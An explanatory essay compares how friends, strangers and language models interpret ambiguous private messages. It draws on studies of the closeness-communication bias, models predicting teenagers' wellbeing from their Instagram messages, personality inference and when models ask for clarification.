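In the first experiment, Dutch students e-mailed ten descriptions of words either to their own friend or to another student's friend. The friends guessed an average of 6.2 words correctly and the strangers 5.8, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only 13.8% of the descriptions written for friends used shared knowledge, and friends guessed correctly from these no more often than from the same writers' other descriptions (about 59% for both).

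The results may understate the friends' advantage. Of the friends, 99% replied, but only 74% of the strangers did. The strangers who replied may have been more motivated than those who didn't, which would have raised the strangers' average. Among the friends, those who were closer guessed slightly more words.

In the second experiment, the pairs played face to face. Friends got 8.1 words right and strangers 7.1, a significant difference. About 0.8 of that one-point gap came from strangers accidentally using forbidden words more often (2.2 times per game, against 1.5 for friends), which had nothing to do with understanding. Pairs in both groups rarely gave up on a word or accepted a wrong answer. The friends were also more motivated, so they may have followed the rules more carefully.

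Friends sometimes use more words than strangers. In a study by Boyle and colleagues (1994), one person described a route on a map and the other drew it. Friends drew more accurate routes than strangers, but they also talked more. *What is Functional Communication*, a review written for people who treat language disorders, counts the same friends as more efficient because they interrupted and talked over each other less. It also cites evidence that people who know each other use more abbreviated language, so friends can abbreviate what they both know and still have longer conversations.

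In a word game, pairs of friends moved about as far in meaning from word to word as pairs of strangers did, though friends might be expected to make leaps that outsiders couldn't follow. Tsang, Lipson and colleagues report this result in *People constrain their semantic associations when talking to both friends and strangers*. Two people took turns saying the first word that came to mind, and a program measured how far each word was in meaning from the ones before. On a scale from 0 to 100, friends averaged 75.5 and strangers 75.7. Both groups made slightly smaller leaps than when they played alone.

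This result doesn't rule out private references, because the rules banned proper nouns, so friends couldn't name a person or place they both knew. The players also couldn't explain an odd association, which they could do in a real conversation. But the result fits the low rate of shared knowledge in the e-mails. Anyone may be able to understand much of what friends write to each other, and the minority of messages that outsiders can't understand may look just as ordinary.

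Pollmann and Krahmer describe two experiments, by Kruger and colleagues (2005) and Riordan and Trichtinger (2017), in which people e-mailed an emotional message to a friend or a stranger. Surprisingly, friends were no better than strangers at detecting the emotion, although they expected to be.

### Overconfidence between friends

The closeness-communication bias is the tendency to overestimate how well one communicates with people one is close to. Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2010) tested for it in both listeners and speakers in *The closeness-communication bias*.

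In the listening experiment, students moved objects around a set of shelves, following instructions from a friend or a stranger. The speaker couldn't see into some of the slots, and the listener knew this. When told to move "the mouse", a listener might see a computer mouse that was visible to both people and a toy mouse in a slot hidden from the speaker. The speaker could only mean the computer mouse.

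Listeners grabbed the hidden object on 24% of trials with a friend and 15% with a stranger. They were about equally likely to look at it at first (63% and 65%), but slower to correct themselves when a friend was speaking. Savitsky and colleagues conclude that everyone starts from their own point of view, and that people make less effort to adjust it for someone they assume sees things as they do.

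The speaking experiments used 20 ambiguous phrases, each with four possible meanings. "What have you been up to?" could express annoyance that the listener is late, interest in how they are, suspicion that they are having an affair, or a playful guess that they are planning a surprise party. Speakers read ten phrases aloud to listeners who faced away from them, trying to convey an assigned meaning each time. Guessing would get 2.5 out of ten right on average.

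Among 30 pairs of students who knew each other well, the friend understood only marginally more than strangers did (p = 0.09). Among 24 married couples, together for an average of 14 years, spouses and strangers did not differ significantly. Yet both speakers and listeners were more confident when the other person was their spouse, and their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

The comparison between spouses and strangers used only 12 sessions, each with two couples, so it could have missed a modest advantage for spouses. The evidence is stronger for the gap between what the speakers expected and what happened, because that gap was significantly larger for friends and spouses than for strangers.

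*Familiarity breeds overconfidence* (2021), a follow-up, examines the roles of belonging to the same group and having had an experience together in producing this overconfidence. It starts from the explanation that people judge what they have in common with a listener mainly from their own point of view and then adjust too little.

Similar errors occur outside friendship and marriage. In an experiment at the University of Konstanz's *Closeness-communication bias* project, children fetching items from a shelf for an adult more often chose ones the adult couldn't see when the adult was their parent rather than an unfamiliar researcher. Researchers at the University of Chicago found that people listening to a language closely related to their own greatly overestimated how well they understood the speaker's intention, and were as confident as if they had heard their native language.

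The bias doesn't appear in every study. In Pollmann and Krahmer's study, e-mail writers expected their readers to get about 7.2 words right when the readers got 6.1, but they were equally overoptimistic about friends and strangers. In the face-to-face game, friends expected higher scores than strangers did and also achieved them. People often seem to overestimate how clear they have been, but it is less certain that friendship always makes this worse.

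### When shared history helps

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments differ in how much a shared past could help. Savitsky and colleagues chose both the phrases and the meanings for their speakers. A husband might know that his wife only says "What have you been up to?" when she is annoyed, but he couldn't rely on this because she might have been told to say it about a surprise party. He also couldn't use anything that had happened that week. He had only her tone of voice as she acted out the meaning she was given.

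In Maya's case, this would be like having an experimenter write her message. The words would then be equally likely whether or not she was hurt, so the right answer would be 0.20 for everyone. A friend who kept using 0.6 and 0.1 would still arrive at 0.60 and be more wrong than the stranger.

The same mistake can happen without an experimenter. Maya might have sent her text while boarding a train, when she would have kept any message short, or she might no longer say "I'm fine" when she isn't. Knowing a person improves an interpretation only if that knowledge still applies to the message, and the friend may feel just as sure when it doesn't.

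The men in Stinson and Ickes's study talked about whatever they liked, and their thoughts wandered to things that had happened elsewhere, some of which a friend would have known about. Such conversations are more like most private messages than a list of ambiguous phrases is. The study is also the more convincing evidence that a close friend can understand things no stranger could, although it included only men and only in-person conversations.

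Savitsky and colleagues suggest that closeness helps most in a domain that two people know well together, such as the kitchen for a chef and a sous-chef. The risk is that they assume it will help as much elsewhere. A colleague of ten years may instantly understand "same as last time" in a message about an invoice, but have no idea what the sender's silence about a divorce means.

### Asking, remembering and being corrected

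A friend doesn't have to settle for 0.60. They can ask Maya whether she is upset. Suppose that when she is hurt, she admits it to a close friend seven times in ten, and that she never claims to be hurt when she isn't. If she says yes, the friend knows. If she says no, the chance that she is hurt falls from 0.60 to 0.31:

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.4) ≈ 0.31

A stranger could ask the same question but might not get the same answer. If Maya would admit it to a stranger only one time in ten, her "no" would lower the stranger's estimate only from 0.20 to 0.18. So a close friend's advantage is partly permission to ask and a better chance of an honest reply. Savitsky and colleagues similarly say that closeness can help people feel comfortable asking when they are confused. Their own experiments gave listeners no feedback on whether they had understood the phrases. According to *What is Functional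 Communication*, people ask more questions when they know the other person.

Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, use "grounding" for the process by which people in a conversation keep their common ground up to date. In their example, Alan says "my dogs" to Barbara and means his feet. Even if she understands him, they still have to reach the mutual belief that he is talking about his feet, so he needs evidence that she is following. A reply such as "then sit down" would provide it, while "what breed?" would show him that he needed to explain.

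Once friends have worked out what Alan means by "my dogs," he can use the phrase again next week. Horton and Gerrig treat common ground as a product of ordinary memory. On this view, a friend who hears "the usual place?" needn't reason about who knows what, because the words bring the place to mind. Rauers et al. (2011), in *With a Little Help From My Spouse*, similarly argue that past experience with a partner can make them easier to interpret. But if common ground depends on ordinary memory, it can also fail as memory does, as when someone remembers a joke but forgets which friend was there.

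Asking is also how a friend could learn figures like 0.6 and 0.1. Suppose Maya has texted "I'm fine, go without me" five times, and the friend found out each time how she really felt. If she was hurt three of those times, 60% is a reasonable but rough estimate. Even if the true figure were 30%, there would be about a 16% chance that she was hurt at least three times out of five.

A friend who never asked Maya would have five guesses and wouldn't know whether any of them were right. If they assumed each time that she was hurt, they could become very confident about a pattern that didn't exist. Knowing her for a long time could then make them confident without making them accurate, as Savitsky and colleagues found with married couples.

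Sometimes the friend learns of a mistake without asking. If the friend cancels the evening and turns up at Maya's door with soup, her face will probably show whether she wanted company. She may also say, "I meant it, I just wanted to sleep." By acting on an interpretation and seeing her reaction, the friend gets a better idea of what she means by those words. Someone who interprets the message from outside and never hears what happened can't learn from the mistake.

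Close friends and partners don't always want to know what the other person is thinking. Simpson, Oriña and Ickes (2003), in *When Accuracy Hurts, and When It Helps*, filmed married couples trying to resolve a problem in their marriage. When one spouse had thoughts that threatened the relationship, the other felt less close afterwards the more accurately they had inferred those thoughts. The study doesn't establish that accuracy made them feel less close, but it suggests a reason someone might prefer to take "I'm fine" at face value. A stranger with nothing at stake would have less reason to avoid the truth, but would also be less likely to suspect that something was wrong.

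## What models do with a person's message history

If a friend understands Maya's "I'm fine, go without me" better than a language model only because the friend knows more about her, a model with the same information should be able to do as well. Her friends probably still have her messages from the past few years on their phones, including every text in which she turned down an invitation.

A message history contains less of what the friend knows than it seems to. In the example, Maya was hurt in one refusal in five, and she used those words with probability 0.6 when she was hurt and 0.1 when she wasn't, so they would appear in 20% of her refusals (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.20). Someone else who is hurt equally often might use them in 20% of refusals whether hurt or not. Counting the words would give the same result for both, but when the words appear, the chance that the writer is hurt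 is 0.60 for Maya and 0.20 for the other person.

A reader has to know how each of them felt on at least some of those evenings to tell the two apart. A friend can ask, but a model can learn it from the messages only if somebody wrote it down, for example if Maya texted the next day that she had been upset.

### How a model gets the history

The simplest method is to paste the messages into the prompt. This keeps their exact wording, but a long history may not fit. A teenager's Instagram archive might contain 26,000 text messages. At 15 tokens each, the archive would be about 390,000 tokens long, which is longer than the average novel in Du and colleagues' test.

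A system with stored memory keeps notes between conversations and adds the relevant ones to later prompts. The notes are much shorter than the conversations, so they lose details that nobody expected to matter. If the note reads only "Maya declined the invitation", the model can't use her wording.

A personal agent is a model that a user has connected to accounts such as e-mail, a calendar and messaging apps so that it can look things up. It might find that the others booked a table before they asked Maya, but only if it searched for the booking. It would also miss anything people said in person.

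In each case, the model receives the history as text in its prompt. Developers can also train a model further, or fine-tune it, on records of what particular people said or did.

### Eighty teenagers' Instagram messages

*Seeing Is Not Knowing* (Ding, Zelazny and colleagues, 2026) tested what models can learn from real private messages. Eighty adolescents aged 12 to 18 donated their Instagram archives, about 2.41 million messages in total, and answered eight questionnaires, mostly about the previous month. Ten models tried to predict their answers.

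The models saw only messages from the 30 days before each questionnaire, although the median archive covered 736 days. The study therefore tests whether a model can tell how someone's month went, and provides little evidence about what it could do with years of messages.

To protect the teenagers' privacy, the researchers ran every model on their own secure system. They could therefore test only downloadable models, which had between 8 and 120 billion parameters, and not the strongest commercial models.

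Ding and colleagues supplied the messages in four ways:

- **Raw messages:** The model received the month's messages in batches.
- **Notes:** The model took notes on up to 25 conversations, chosen for their length, how recent they were and how much the teenager wrote in them, then combined the notes into a summary.
- **Search by question:** A program found the passages that best matched the wording of the questionnaire.
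- **Search by everyday phrasing:** The program instead looked for ways people might mention the same thing in a chat, such as saying that they can't sleep because they keep doing something.

Using notes instead of raw messages raised the share of exactly correct answers by an average of 3.6 percentage points, and using everyday phrasing instead of the questionnaire's wording raised it by 3.2 points. The table shows the averages for the ten models with everyday phrasing.

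| Questionnaire | Exact answers | Random guessing | Closeness of overall score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 84.6% | 50% | 87.2% | 0.31 |
| Bad experiences with peers | 74.9% | 20% | 91.6% | 0.27 |
| Talking about mental health | 38.0% | 20% | 82.0% | 0.38 |
| Problematic social media use | 33.6% | 20% | 74.0% | −0.23 |
| Support from friends | 28.2% | 20% | 69.4% | −0.22 |
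| Social media and sleep | 24.4% | 22.5% | 73.9% | 0.05 |
| Comparing oneself with others | 22.0% | 20% | 83.3% | −0.14 |
| Belonging | 15.9% | 14% | 76.1% | 0.05 |

The correlation measures whether the models gave higher scores to the teenagers who reported higher scores. A value of 1 is a perfect correlation, and zero means no relationship. The models had some success with the first three questionnaires, which are largely about things that happen in messages, such as insults, exclusion and conversations about self-harm. With around 80 people, a correlation has to be at least about 0.22 from zero to be statistically significant, so the two largest negative values are borderline and the other three could easily be chance.

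Random guessing is also a low standard. The discrimination questions have yes-or-no answers, and if 85% of the teenagers' answers were "no", a reader who always answered "no" would do as well as the models. Ding and colleagues did not test a baseline like this. The positive correlation for discrimination is better evidence that the models learned something about individuals.

### Close predictions that don't tell people apart

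The closeness scores look much better than the correlations. For one person, closeness is calculated as:

closeness = 1 − |predicted score − actual score| / (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

Suppose three teenagers score 2, 3 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, and three readers try to predict their scores:

| Reader's predictions | Average closeness | Ranking of the teenagers |
|---|---|---|
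| 3, 3, 3 | 83% | None |
| 3.2, 3.0, 2.8 | 80% | Backwards |
| 1, 2, 3 | 75% | Perfect |

Only the third reader can tell the teenagers apart, but it has the lowest closeness. The first reader knows only that most people score near the middle.

The models' predictions about social comparison resemble the second reader's. On average, they were 83.3% close to the teenagers' real scores, but they varied less than half as much as those scores and correlated slightly negatively with them.

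Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, found a similar problem in four survey datasets, where models predicted people's answers from descriptions of those people. In all four, the average of the other participants' answers to each question was a more accurate prediction than the models', by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. The models' predictions explained 1.8% to 10.8% of the variation in how individuals differed from the average.

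Some of that variation is noise, because people don't always give the same answer twice. Ahn and colleagues estimated that 61% of the variation was stable, using data from people who had answered the same questions about four weeks apart. Noise therefore could not explain most of what the model missed.

Most of the stable part was specific to particular questions. Someone might like jazz more than most people do and cilantro less, and a general description of them wouldn't necessarily reveal either preference. The model captured about a third of people's general tendency to answer high or low, but only a tenth of these question-specific differences. People's own earlier answers to the same questions captured 58% of the question-specific differences.

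Longer descriptions of a person improved the model's predictions a little. In one dataset, the predictions explained 0.10% of the variation with no description, 2.19% with basic demographic facts and 4.44% with a full record of the person's earlier survey answers. A simple statistical method reached 9.00% with the same records, though it could also learn from other people's answers to the question.

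Fine-tuning made the predictions vary almost as much as the real answers in that dataset, but they captured less of the question-specific differences than before. A model can therefore produce a realistic range of answers without accurately predicting which person gave which answer.

Survey answers are different from private messages, but the distinction applies to Maya too. A description of her personality might include the general fact that she is easily hurt, but it probably wouldn't include something as specific as what she means by "I'm fine, go without me."

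### Support offered and support felt

To see where predictions went wrong, Ding and colleagues examined 204 reasoning traces, the text a model generates before it answers. Half came from more accurate predictions and half from less accurate ones.

Ding and colleagues conclude that models often treat visible behaviour as evidence of what a person felt. In one trace, the model found that friends listened to a teenager and offered practical help, and it predicted a support score of 3.8 out of 4, but the teenager's actual score was 0. In another, affectionate emojis and shared activities led a model to predict a belonging score of 7, the maximum, for someone who had scored 2.

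Models also draw wrong conclusions from what a person's messages leave out. One predicted that a teenager would score 0 for problematic use because it found no message that linked social media to anxiety or to avoiding other activities. The teenager had scored 3.33 out of 4. The instructions allowed models to decline to answer when they had too little evidence.

The belonging example is better evidence for the conclusion than the support example. The support questionnaire mostly asks how often a friend sent certain kinds of message, such as one "to help me through a problem". A reader could in principle find those messages in the archive. A teenager who reported none might have forgotten them or felt that the friends weren't trying to help. The low scores for support may therefore reflect disagreements about what happened as well as how it felt.

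The researchers also labelled every sentence in the traces, but their counts don't settle the matter either. In both the less accurate and the more accurate traces, about 1% of sentences contained a guess about a teenager's feelings that lacked enough evidence. Models rechecked their earlier reasoning in 37% of sentences in the more accurate traces, against 28% in the less accurate ones. A trace may also not faithfully record how the model reached its answer.

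The models sometimes misidentified whom a message was about. One model predicted that a teenager often talked with friends about mental health, based partly on messages in which the teenager responded to friends' disclosures. The teenager had reported no such conversations.

These results are much weaker than those from the emotional stories, where models working from transcripts did at least as well as students. Those storytellers were describing their feelings to a camera, while teenagers chatting with friends have less reason to say whether they feel they belong.

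The study didn't test friends on the same task, so it can't show whether they would have done better. A friend might know that someone felt lonely despite the affectionate messages. But the friend might have sent some of those messages and assumed they had helped. The sample came from a study of depression and suicide risk that deliberately recruited many adolescents at high risk. Friendly messages could be a worse guide to their feelings than to other teenagers'.

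### Comparisons with friends and spouses

Older research seems to show that computers judge personality more accurately than friends do. *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) used data from 86,220 volunteers who had completed a 100-item personality questionnaire. A computer program predicted their scores from their Facebook likes, and their Facebook friends rated them on a questionnaire. The program's predictions correlated with the volunteers' own scores at 0.56, compared with 0.49 for the friends' ratings.

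According to Stanford University's *New Stanford research finds computers are better judges of personality than friends*, the program needed 10 Likes to judge personality more accurately than a colleague, 70 for a friend or roommate, 150 for a family member and 300 for a spouse. The average user had about 227 Likes, which would put the program's accuracy between a family member's and a spouse's.

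The friends and relatives used a questionnaire with only 10 items. Short questionnaires are usually less precise, so the result may understate how well friends and relatives knew the volunteers. The study also treated the volunteers' views of their own personalities as correct, though a close friend might reasonably dispute them.

In a newer study, *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues had models such as ChatGPT and Claude estimate people's personality scores from either daily video diaries or recordings of them saying whatever came to mind. The models' estimates agreed with the speakers' own ratings about as well as, or better than, friends' and relatives' ratings typically do.

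The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell* opens by suggesting that AI may understand people better than close family and friends do, but later notes that the study didn't test this. The study included just over 160 people, and none of their friends or relatives judged them from the same recordings, so the comparison relies on friends' judgments in other studies.

Personality is also easier to infer than the meaning of a message. A personality score describes how someone usually is, so a reader can combine hundreds of small clues, and misreading one hardly matters. Someone reading Maya's text needs to know how she feels tonight. A model could judge her personality better than her friend does and still not know that the others left her out last month.

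### Learning one speaker's habits

A model could also learn what a speaker means from experience. Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, tested this with a game in which a model builds structures from coloured blocks for two speakers, who both sometimes leave out a colour or a number. For example, if a speaker asks for three blue blocks and then "two blocks" beside them, the natural inference is that those two should also be blue.

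The natural inference is always right for one speaker, Pia, but for the other, Lisa, it is right for only 4 of the 12 incomplete instructions, although what she literally says is always reliable. Each speaker also gives eight complete instructions. After every attempt, the model sees the structure the speaker wanted, which is like the feedback a friend gets when Maya explains how she really felt.

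In the first version of the game, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 4 after each attempt. On incomplete instructions, GPT-5.1's ratings were 0.6 points lower with Lisa than with Pia, Gemini 2.5 Pro's were 0.28 points lower and Claude Opus 4.5's were 0.1 points lower. The difference was larger for people than for any of the models. When Gemini had worked with Lisa first, its ratings stayed low after it switched to Pia, which was unusual among people.

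In the second version, the model could ask one question per instruction. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and a question cost 5. If the natural inference has a probability p of being right, the expected scores are:

without asking: 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

with asking: 10 − 5 = 5

So asking is worthwhile when p is below 0.75. A player who has learned the speakers' habits should never question Pia (p = 1) and always question Lisa's incomplete instructions (p = 1/3), but none of the models did this.

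| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures | Approximate net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% | 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% | 166 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% | 225 |

You can calculate the net scores from the other columns, assuming 40 instructions per game. A player who knew both speakers from the start could score 340. Gemini built more structures correctly than GPT-5.1 but finished with fewer points because it lost almost 60 by asking Pia unnecessary questions.

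Most surprisingly, GPT-5.1 never asked Lisa anything, even though its confidence ratings showed the clearest difference between the speakers. A model can evidently recognise that a speaker is hard to interpret without acting on it.

People asked questions on 37.1% of Lisa's instructions and 27.5% of Pia's, so they adapted modestly. These figures include only the half of participants who asked at least one question. Participants also lost no points for asking and received no answers, so the comparison with the models is loose.

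Interpreting Maya's texts would be harder in some ways, because her habits may change and she won't always reveal what she meant. The models had 20 consecutive instructions from each speaker, immediate feedback and only one habit to learn, yet they didn't use this information efficiently. That is a reason to doubt that a long message history would be enough on its own.

### When models ask for clarification

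A model's questions normally go to its user. Someone who pastes Maya's text into a chatbot could tell it whether she had been left out recently, but might not know how she feels, which only Maya can say.

*When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) summarises studies from 2023 to 2025 in which models asked for clarification less often than people did and tended to assume common ground instead. For example, when a request could refer to any of several jackets, models tended to pick one. The newer models in the building game did not all do this. In a trial run where questions carried no penalty, they asked about almost every incomplete instruction.

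Asking more clarifying questions doesn't always improve accuracy. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) compared several strategies in conversations with simulated users. On one set of ambiguous questions, a strategy that relied heavily on clarifying questions reduced incorrect assumptions from an average of 0.81 to 0.28, but accuracy fell from 63.5% to 59.8%. Conversations more than doubled in length, and many of the added questions were repetitive or irrelevant. The best strategy on that set improved accuracy by only about two percentage points.

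Ding and colleagues suggest that a model reading private messages should separate what it observed from what it inferred, then ask about what remains unclear. For example, it could report that friends offered help several times and ask the teenager whether that felt supportive. They did not test this idea, but it would suit someone asking about their own messages. If the user is asking about a message from Maya, the model could instead suggest a tactful question to send her.

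### Information that arrives over several turns

Useful answers can come too late if the model has already settled on an interpretation. Laban and colleagues (2025) compared models given complete instructions in one message with models given the same information in pieces over several turns. According to *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), performance fell by about 30% when the information arrived in pieces.

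Researchers disagree about the cause. Laban and colleagues mainly blamed the models for becoming less reliable over several turns, and *SeDT* (2026) adds that models can give too little weight to important details from the middle of a conversation. *Intent Mismatch* instead emphasises the gap between what users mean and how models interpret it. It also notes that the simulated users never corrected a model's wrong assumptions, though many real users would. Rewriting the users' messages to clarify their intentions recovered much of the lost performance, which suggests that the models could usually do the task when the request was clear.

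Training can also help models handle incomplete instructions. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained five models, including small Llama models, using their own answers to full instructions as examples, and concludes that training can largely close the performance gap that incomplete instructions cause. The test had only about 100 instructions per task, but the result suggests that the weakness is not permanent.

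These studies don't establish how much worse the newest models still do over several turns. A user can avoid most of the risk by putting Maya's text, the invitation and what happened last month in a single message. If the user adds those details only after the model has said that she probably wants a quiet night, starting a new conversation that includes them all may be safer.
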